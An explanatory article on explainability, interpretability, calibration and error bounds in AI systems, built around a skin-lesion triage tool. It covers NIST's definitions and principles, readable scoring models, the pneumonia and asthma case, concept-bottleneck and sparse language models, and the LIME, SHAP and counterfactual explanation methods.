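# Explainability, Interpretability and Error Bounds in AI Systems for Specialists, Domain Experts and Novices

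## What users ask of an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how AI systems can give people reasons for their outputs. Interest in it goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and returned once neural networks, whose calculations are too large for anyone to read through, began to contribute to decisions about people's lives. Related research measures how often such systems are wrong and tries to set an upper limit on their error rate. Both serve people who must act on outputs they did not work out themselves, and who differ greatly in what they know and what they have to decide.

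A clinic assistant in her second week photographs a patient's mole with a tool that classifies skin lesions, and the tool returns "melanoma, 80%". A dermatologist then has to decide whether to cut the mole out. The engineer who maintains the software never meets the patient, but she is called when the tool starts misclassifying moles.

All three want to know why the tool gave this output, what it means for their own task, and how wrong it could be, but the same answers would not satisfy them all. The engineer needs a long, technical answer to "why" so she can find out whether the network responded to the mole or to a pen mark on the skin beside it. The dermatologist would like the reason in terms he already uses, such as an irregular border, which he can check in the photograph. That reason is close to useless to the assistant, who has not learned to judge a border.

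The three users also want different information about error. The engineer wants error rates by camera, lesion type and skin colour, while the dermatologist wants the rate for patients like the one being examined. The assistant mostly needs a rule for when to retake the picture, when to fetch someone and when the patient can go home.

The clinic is invented, but the English health service uses a similar tool called DERM. NICE, which advises the service on treatments and devices, covers it in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Healthcare assistants, nurses or medical photographers typically take the pictures. DERM assigns each lesion one of seven types, choosing the most severe if the lesion has features of several. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent cancer pathway, and a dermatologist remotely reviews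 cases labelled cancer or pre-cancer. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, clinics may run DERM on its own or have a health professional give each case a "second read". NICE recommends DERM for three years, on condition that the company gathers more evidence during that time.

The engineer is an *AI specialist*, someone who builds, tests or audits AI models. The dermatologist is a *domain expert*, with skill in the field where the system operates but not necessarily in AI. The assistant is a *novice operator*, who uses the system with little training in AI or the task. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York, uses nearly the same groups: designers, expert users and lay users. Ward adds that developers mostly need the logic of the whole model, while end users need reasons for single decisions. People can outgrow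 these roles. An assistant who has photographed two thousand moles is hardly a novice at the task, though she may still know nothing about neural networks. Experiments are needed to show how much the groups differ in what helps them.

### Explaining a mechanism, interpreting an output

Users may ask why an AI system produced an output and what that output means for them. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that these are separate requirements and that a system can meet one while failing the other. Much of the literature treats them as one question. In the report, *explainability* means that the system can give reasons that describe how an output arose. *Interpretability* means that a person can make sense of the output in terms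 of their own task and goals.

Broniatowski's simplest example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's internal program detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic, which the driver can do without knowing the explanation.

For example, a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats might put the chance of a bacterial infection at 5–10% and recommend against a prescription. An explanation would only list the patient's symptoms and the weight the model gives to each, and show how they add up to 5–10%. An interpretation would instead be that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, they may have unpleasant side effects, and needless use breeds resistance that harms other people.

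The examples draw on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and judgement on which Broniatowski has published. It holds that people who see a number or a text form two kinds of mental record in parallel, one of the detail and one of the bare meaning, or "gist". They prefer to decide using the least precise gist that still separates their options. Because people do not derive the gist from the detail, a fuller account of the mechanism will not by itself give the assistant the meaning she lacks. According to the theory, experts also rely on gist more than novices do within their own field, so the dermatologist may want less detail than his training would suggest.

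Broniatowski concludes from this that explainability mainly serves developers, who have to debug and improve systems, and that interpretability serves regulators, policymakers and general users. He adds that the division is not absolute, since a developer who also knows medicine can infer clinical meaning directly from the mechanism. His evidence comes mostly from psychological research on how people read texts and weigh risks, with only a little preliminary data on people using AI systems. The distinction between explainability and interpretability therefore looks sound, but the claim about who needs which is still a prediction.

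Describing a 5–10% chance as "virtually no chance", as in the antibiotic example, means that somebody has decided the risk is small enough to ignore. That may be fair for a sore throat, though Broniatowski himself notes that a physician might prescribe anyway to be on the safe side. It would be reckless for a melanoma. A plain-language interpretation can hide this judgement about tolerable error from users, which is a good reason to address "how wrong could it be?" separately.

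NIST has since adopted the distinction in its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In the framework, explainability covers "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did and what the decision means to the user.

Machine-learning authors often use "interpretability" and "explainability" in other ways. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some distinguish the two terms and others use them interchangeably. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) almost reverses NIST's definitions, using interpretability to mean how well a human understands a model's internal mechanics and explainability to mean the ability to give a reason after the fact. Broniatowski quotes another version from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls a model interpretable if its builders have constrained its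 form to make it useful or true to the field, and explainable if it needs a second model to account for it. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 practitioners and researchers to define both words and found no consensus.

NIST's usage is best for comparing users because it separates the engineer's question, "Why?", from the assistant's question, "What do I do now?" Under this usage, the study of a network's inner workings needs its full name, *mechanistic interpretability*.

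### NIST's four principles

In another NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out four requirements for systems that need to be explainable, and they accept that some systems do not need to be.

The principle that Phillips and colleagues call *explanation* requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or workings. It sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable reason would satisfy it. Their *meaningful* principle adds that the intended recipient must understand the explanation. A neuroscience professor describes the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and her parents, and Phillips and colleagues expect AI systems to adjust their explanations in the same way. They also note that what people find meaningful changes with experience.

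*Explanation accuracy* requires that an explanation correctly describe how the system reached its output, whether or not the output is right. The skin tool could correctly label a melanoma but provide a false explanation, or mislabel a harmless mole and provide an accurate one. Researchers usually call the match between an explanation and what the model computed *faithfulness*.

Users can get an explanation in two broad ways. An *inherently interpretable model*, such as a small decision tree, is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, so the model is its own explanation. A *post-hoc explanation*, such as a heat map over the photograph, comes from a separate method applied after the model has run. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that endlessly many explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches the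 process behind it, and the end user may have no way to tell which kind they have. They would prefer a plausible explanation to the true one when a service robot puzzles its owner, but they insist on the true one for accident investigations and legal compliance. A dermatologist who uses a heat map to decide whether to operate is surely closer to the second situation.

Making an explanation more accurate can make it harder to understand. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado alert, which rightly omits nearly all of the forecasters' reasons for issuing it because people have to act quickly. An engineer tracing a fault, by contrast, needs pages of technical detail.

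*Knowledge limits* concern the answer itself rather than the explanation of it. A system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it reaches sufficient confidence. Phillips and colleagues describe a program that identifies bird species. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it finds no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that the image quality is too low to identify the species. They count such a refusal as both an answer and an explanation. For the clinic assistant, it may be the best explanation available, because blur is a problem she can fix. Declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low is called *abstention*.

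The requirement of "sufficient confidence" connects explanation to error bounds, but it has little meaning until someone sets a threshold and shows that the confidence figure is related to accuracy. Phillips and colleagues leave both tasks to the designer, so a system could meet the wording of the principle with a badly chosen threshold and a confidence figure unrelated to how often it is right.

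The software also doesn't always detect when a lesion is outside its scope. DERM is unsuitable for lesions on the palms and soles, on mucous membranes, around nails or under hair, and the company's figures put about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway outside its scope. NICE notes that patients with lesions on the palms and soles typically go straight to a dermatologist, so presumably a member of staff has to recognise the limit before anyone uploads a picture, and in the invented clinic that could well be the newest employee.

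### Confidence, calibration and bounds

When an AI system labels a mole "melanoma, 80%", the percentage is the system's confidence in that one diagnosis. Nobody can check the percentage against that case alone, because the mole either is a melanoma or is not.

*Calibration* is the agreement, across many cases, between a tool's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the engineer collects all the answers the tool gave at 80% confidence, and 80 in every 100 prove correct, the tool is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is useful, but a well-calibrated tool can still be uninformative. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer. A program that ignored the photograph and put every patient's risk at 6% would be perfectly calibrated across those referrals, but it would not help the dermatologist tell which patients are more likely to have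 cancer.

An *error bound* is a stated limit on how often or how far a system errs, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, was 94.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84.7% to 98.1%. DERM therefore missed about 6 cancers in 100, and the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 15 in 100. A bound can also be expressed as a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers (such as "melanoma or atypical mole") designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The set's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the correct answer.

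An error bound also has to cover the error the user cares about. Among 1,000 referred lesions, about 60 would be cancers, based on NICE's 6%. At the rates from that same study, which found that DERM correctly cleared 73.3% of harmless lesions, the tool would catch about 56 cancers and miss about 4. It would also clear about 689 harmless lesions and falsely flag about 251. A dermatologist who opens a flagged case would therefore find cancer about 18 times in 100, while a patient whose lesion was cleared would have about a 5 in 1,000 risk that it is cancer. The engineer needs the tool's 94% sensitivity, but the dermatologist and the patient need these other two figures. The figures also depend on which study is used. A second study found that DERM cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, which would about double the false alarms.

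Users also need to know what conditions an accuracy figure applies to. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. Of two main studies of DERM, one had no participants with black skin and the other had 1% with black skin. The company's more recent data show no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but NICE's committee judged the numbers too small to be conclusive and asked for a health professional to review every case in this group. An assistant who has heard only "94%" would not know that the figure may not hold for a patient with black or brown skin.

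### Reasons and uncertainty together

This information is meant to help people decide when to rely on the system. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong. People also sometimes reject its advice when it is right.

In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that users need both a system's reasons and its uncertainty to learn quickly how far to trust it. "Trust calibration" here refers to the person's trust, not the tool's percentages, and "interpretable" means what NIST calls explainable. The paper considers military coalitions, where an analyst may have to use an ally's unfamiliar software on data unlike anything the software was trained on, with no time to learn by experience where it fails. A new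 clinic assistant is in a fairly similar position.

In one hypothetical example, a network identifies enemy vehicles from camera images, and an explanation shows that it relied on a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, and so suspects a mistake. In another case, the network makes an error on a vehicle whose pattern was absent from the training images. The analyst can detect this error because the network reports high *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, by contrast, comes from inherent randomness, and more data would not remove it. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst in this second case, because it may be meaningless for an image so unlike the training data.

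Tomsett and colleagues make a good argument for supplying both explanations and uncertainty estimates, but they ran no experiment to test it and call their own scenario somewhat contrived. They cite evidence that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and they concede that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to validate. As of 2020 they knew of no systematic studies of how such uncertainty affects decisions.

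Their first case also depends on the analyst already knowing how the enemy paints its vehicles. A dermatologist has equivalent knowledge and could dismiss a diagnosis that rested on a pen mark. The assistant might not know that a pen mark is irrelevant, so the explanation does little for her, and the warning helps only if it comes with an instruction.

People hold four competing views on how to meet these demands. Some want developers to use models whose whole calculation a person can follow, at least where the stakes are high. Others would fit each explanation to what the user knows and has to decide. A third group takes a more statistical approach, treating explanations as secondary to a guaranteed error rate and asking the system to abstain when it cannot meet that rate. A fourth group would leave the inner workings to specialists, who inspect the model on behalf of everyone else who relies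 on it.

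## Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. When a decision can harm people's health or take away their freedom, she wants developers to use inherently interpretable models rather than attach explanations to *black boxes*. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret.

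Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, people could throw the black box away and use the explanation. If an explanation agrees with the skin tool on 90% of moles, the dermatologist can't tell whether the mole in front of him is among the other 10%.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the outputs of one that doesn't.

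A readable model avoids both problems because it is its own explanation. Readers can also see what its calculation leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short formula gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers per person, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

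The logical argument doesn't quite hold, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The tool would have labelled this mole benign if its border were regular" may be true, and the engineer can check it by running the tool again. Rudin concedes that an explanation would have exposed a well-known fault in a neural network that read chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" on the image. Her case is strongest when someone, like the dermatologist, must act on the reason for a single output and can't test it.

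### Scores, rules and curves

Point-scoring systems are the easiest readable models to picture, and doctors have written hundreds of them. Suppose the clinic replaced its neural network with a scorecard that uses these made-up points. The score starts at −3, and the user adds 2 if the mole has an irregular border, 1 if it is more than 6 mm across, and 1 if the patient is over 60. A 67-year-old with an 8 mm mole that has an irregular border scores −3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 1.

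The formula 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total, x, into a risk of melanoma, where e is about 2.718. A total of 1 gives a risk of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Findings | Total | Risk of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −3 | 5% |
| Size alone, or age alone | −2 | 12% |
| Border alone, or size and age together | −1 | 27% |
| Border and one other | 0 | 50% |
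| All three | 1 | 73% |

The engineer can check this model completely, because it has only eight combinations of answers. She would notice at once that no mole can score above 73%, however alarming it looks. She would still need patient records to check the card's calibration.

The dermatologist can dispute a single line of the card. If he thinks the border is regular, he takes away two points and the risk falls from 73% to 27%. He can also see that the card has no line for a mole that has changed in recent months, and can take that into account himself.

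The assistant can measure the mole, look up the patient's age and do the sum, and she may notice if a colleague has typed 76 instead of 46. But she can't judge the border, and the card has no instructions for what to do about a risk of 27%. In NIST's terms the card is fully explainable, but she can interpret its output only once the clinic adds a threshold for referral.

A real card would take its points from data. RiskSLIM, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, looks for the whole-number points from −10 to 10 that best fit past outcomes, with a penalty for each input it uses. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker but tends to lose accuracy. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him finish.

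A *rule list* is a series of if–then statements that the user tries in order until one applies. CORELS, another algorithm that Rudin describes, produced a list that first predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS looks for the list that minimises the sum of the error rate and a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a rule stays only if it removes at least one error per 100 cases. Rule lists may suit the assistant better than scores, because a rule can end in an action, such as fetching the dermatologist for any mole on the palm or sole. But this kind of list doesn't give the dermatologist a risk figure.

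*Generalized additive models* use curves instead of points. The model has one curve for each input, and it adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's values:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a fixed starting value, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is the curve for age. The model converts the total into a risk, much as the card does. The card is a crude additive model whose age curve stays flat until 60 and then jumps by one point. A fitted curve can rise gradually, or rise and then fall, so it follows the data more closely. A person can still look up exactly what age contributed to a prediction, although even data scientists sometimes misread plots of these curves.

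### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of how readable models are useful. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

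The data contained that pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew ways to fix that problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received faster treatment and so looked safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a weighted sum in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

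Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. The model learned the asthma pattern too, but as a separate term that an expert could delete or redraw. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had a strange gap between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because staff had recorded normal heart rates as 0.

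The readable model learned something just as dangerous as the others did, but people could spot the error if they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. An engineer with no medical training might have missed it, and the clinic assistant almost certainly would have. Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole problem, because wheezing is a separate input and could partly cause the model to underestimate the risk in the same way.

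The asthma term is a mistake only for some uses. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients get, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

### The price in accuracy

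Many people in machine learning assume that a readable model must be less accurate, and in the pneumonia project it sometimes was. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

The additive model did much better. On the dataset Caruana and colleagues used, it scored 0.858 when it could include a few pairs of inputs, while the two black boxes they tested scored 0.846 and 0.849. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783 and the best black box scored 0.784.

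Rudin reports similar results elsewhere. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, readable models performed as well as black boxes. When she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin also points out that the rule list from CORELS is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but not that a rule list can match the best complex model.

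Rudin's general argument that accurate readable models should exist is based on the *Rashomon set*, her term for all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Limited data can't single out one correct model, so this set is often large and varied, and a larger set is more likely to include a simple model. She offers this as a theory and doesn't claim that a simple model always exists. Very different algorithms often score about the same on one dataset, which is decent evidence for the theory.

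This abundance of good models also causes problems. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with nearly identical accuracy can give contradictory reasons for the same case. They make this point about post-hoc explanations, but it also applies to readable models. Two skin cards could be equally accurate even though one gives points for age and the other for the number of moles. Each card would accurately show how its score was calculated, but a patient could reasonably ask why the clinic chose one over the other.

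Rudin's argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or prior arrests. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing on its own. The skin card avoids this problem only because someone has already judged that the border is irregular. If the dermatologist has to make that judgment, the card saves little work, and if a neural network makes it, the card depends on a black box.

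For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures, such as the throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are derived from. The user can see which parts the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar. A dermatologist could see that the network had matched the borders of two skin lesions without knowing whether it had responded to their shape or to the lighting.

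Long lists of inputs also make a model hard to follow. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and the hospital-return data had thousands of inputs. A doctor can read any one curve from such a model but could hardly follow the whole calculation.

Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would make companies report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, because it requires someone to measure how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses in each case. Building the readable model still takes time and expertise that many organisations lack. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equally good decisions, which depend on how people use the model.

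### Language models built to be readable

Language models, which produce text, have billions of adjustable numbers, which makes them far harder to read than a scorecard. One way to make them more readable is a *concept bottleneck*. The network first scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then computes the answer from those scores alone. For the skin tool, the network would score "irregular border" and "several colours", and the formula would add up the scores as the card does.

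*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard whatever the concept list leaves out. Concept scores can also encode information that their labels don't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The sum is still correct, but the "sports" label is misleading.

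Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that their models classify text as well as black-box models, and sometimes better. They describe generating text as the harder task. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with concepts the network learns itself at several layers, so someone presumably has to work out what each one means.

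Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs have built a much larger version, Steerling-8B, which uses more than 33,000 named concepts. The score for each possible next piece of text is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and an uninterpreted remainder. A user can look up how much a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" added to a score.

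By the company's measure, concepts account for about 88% of the base model's output, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the model lost too much ability without it, so Madsen and colleagues kept it. The concept layer holds only about 4% of the model's parameters. People still can't read the rest of the network, which determines which concepts are present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that a person could understand the entire model.

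By the company's own figures, the base model averages 51.6 on a set of benchmarks, against 57.8 for six open models of similar size. The gap is wider among versions trained to follow instructions, at 33.6 against 45.4 for five other models. Readability may not explain the whole difference, because the other base models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. When the company trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, it found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the drop did not grow with scale.

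In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. A *weight* is the strength of one connection in a network, and in ordinary language models almost every weight is nonzero. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed parts of the model until only the smallest *circuit* that could still do the task remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

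One circuit uses just 9 connections to determine whether a quotation should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Another averages over the preceding text to track how deeply brackets are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and the model did make that error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit. In follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense even individually, far more than in ordinary models.

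Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Reading them also takes specialist skill. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

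## Explanations fitted to each user

A readable model shows every user the same calculation. The engineer may want all of it, but the assistant can't judge a mole's border, even if she can see how many points it adds. Supporters of fitted explanations would keep the most accurate model available, even if it isn't readable, and produce a separate explanation for each user. If a network catches melanomas that the scorecard misses, they don't think patients should lose that benefit so that staff can follow a calculation few of them need.

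They also argue that a clinic usually buys its software and can't rebuild it, but can still use several explanation methods that only require someone to submit inputs and read the outputs.

### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect of an explanation. He complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuition about this, and that those who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

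One of Miller's main findings is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else. He calls the alternative the *foil*. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why it didn't choose octopus, the leg count doesn't help, and the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. Similarly, a dermatologist who expected an atypical mole needs a different reason for "melanoma" from one who expected a wart.

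Asking for a contrast can make the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

People also expect explanations to be selective. In Miller's example, spiders and beetles differ in their eyes and wings too, but the answer mentions only their legs. Causes satisfy people better than statistics, so "most lesions like this are melanomas" is a poor answer to "why?" on its own. Explanation is also social, since explainers adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes, and the listener can ask follow-up questions.

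All this research is about people explaining things to people, and an explanation can satisfy someone without being useful. Choosing which reasons to show also gives power to whoever chooses. For example, a company could set its skin tool to show the most medical-sounding reason and leave out the pen mark.

### Starting from the user's question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question, and sort users' questions into nine kinds. (This is a different Miller, who works at IBM.) Four kinds concern the system in general: what data it learned from, what its output is, how well it performs and how it works overall. The other five concern a single case:

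- Why this output?
- Why not a different one?
- What if an input changed?
- What would have to change to get a different output?
- What could change without affecting the output?

Liao and colleagues used this question bank to interview 20 people, mostly designers, who worked on IBM's AI products. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the nine kinds. In most of the interviewees' examples, users wanted an explanation to help them do something. A manager using a tool that predicts late deliveries, for example, needs to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next, because a phone call might fix a smaller problem but nothing can be done about a storm. A designer of a clinical tool reported that doctors dislike explanations like "this is how I do it, take it or leave it" and want help with everything around the decision, such as published evidence that matches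 their patient.

Another interviewee reported that users were unsure what to do with an output and how to fit it into their other work. The assistant has the same problem, and explaining the model's reasoning doesn't solve it. The study is limited because it relies on designers at one company to report what users want. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later proposed that design teams collect users' questions first, then choose explanation methods and evaluate the result against those questions.

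A user's purpose may be a better guide than their job title to the explanation they need. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 35 researchers and 32 online workers rated 12 qualities of an explanation for different purposes. For auditing a model, faithfulness ranked first and completeness rose to third. For a first look at what a system can do, ease of understanding tied for first. The researchers' ratings varied with the purpose but not significantly with the application, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. A dermatologist deciding whether to buy an AI tool may therefore need a different explanation than when using it with a patient. The participants rated imagined situations, so the survey measures what people think they would want.

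### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the largest early attempt to build such systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year programme that started in May 2017. Eleven teams worked on models and ways of presenting explanations, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue.

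Gunning and Aha list six questions that such a user might ask a system. Two are about reasons, namely why the system gave this output and why it didn't give another. The other four are when the system gets things right, when it gets them wrong, when the user can rely on it and how to fix a mistake, so the explainable AI programme also needed information about error.

DARPA funded readable models and neural networks modified to learn more explainable features, as well as post-hoc explanations. It assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, and illustrated this with a graph that Gunning and Aha call "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measurements.

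Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them personally guided by researchers. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for the extra information to help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of understanding an explanation could also worsen performance. The presentation gives no effect sizes, and users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, because establishing that takes controlled experiments.

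### Local surrogate models

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), builds a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single case. It samples inputs near that case, runs the complicated model on them, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to its outputs (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). The features with large weights become the explanation.

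For a photograph, the software divides the picture into patches and hides different combinations of them. Suppose the skin tool gives a mole a 55% probability of melanoma. Hiding the mole's lower edge reduces this to 25%, hiding a pen mark reduces it to 45%, and hiding both reduces it to 15%. All four results fit a simple sum that starts at 15 percentage points and adds 30 if the edge is visible and 10 if the pen mark is visible. A real picture has dozens of patches whose effects depend on each other, so the sum fits only approximately, and LIME gives more weight to altered copies that closely resemble the original. The points for each patch apply only to this photograph, so the software has to start again for the next mole.

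Probabilities are awkward to fit with a sum because a sum can exceed 100%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the sum to the *logit* instead, the same kind of total that the scorecard converted into a risk. This avoids impossible probabilities, but the weights are no longer in percentage points, which the dermatologist would probably find easier to read.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP is a family of methods that uses them to divide a model's output among its inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output from revealing that input to the model, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

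Suppose a version of the skin tool uses two measurements, border and diameter. For one mole, it gives a melanoma probability of 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the border only, 0.20 with the diameter only and 0.55 with both. In practice, the software often represents an unknown measurement by averaging over values from other patients.

| Order | Border adds | Diameter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Border first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 |
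| Diameter first | 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.175 |

The two averages sum to 0.45, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.55. On its own, the border would add 0.20 and the diameter 0.10, or 0.30 in total. The other 0.15 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them.

If the model lost the border measurement, it would have only the diameter, and the probability would fall by 0.35. The border's 0.275 is easy to mistake for the size of that fall, and a dermatologist would have to know about the averaging to see why the numbers differ.

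The method needs four probabilities for two inputs, and the number doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs need more than a million. Software therefore usually uses shortcuts or estimates. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (Alkhateeb and Solaiman, 2025) describes SHAP as highly suitable for developers but only moderately suitable for domain experts, partly because of its complexity. SHAP also lets the engineer combine the values from thousands of patients to see which inputs the model relies on overall.

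### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The software searches altered versions of the case for the one closest to the original that gets a different result. Suppose the clinic refers any mole with a melanoma probability of at least 25%. If a regular border would have lowered this mole's probability to 12%, but a smaller diameter only to 30%, the explanation is "the tool would not have referred this mole if its border were regular". This answers a contrastive question directly, in the form Miller says people prefer.

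A counterfactual compares the model's output for an irregular border with its output for a regular one, whereas a Shapley value compares the output with and without information about the border.

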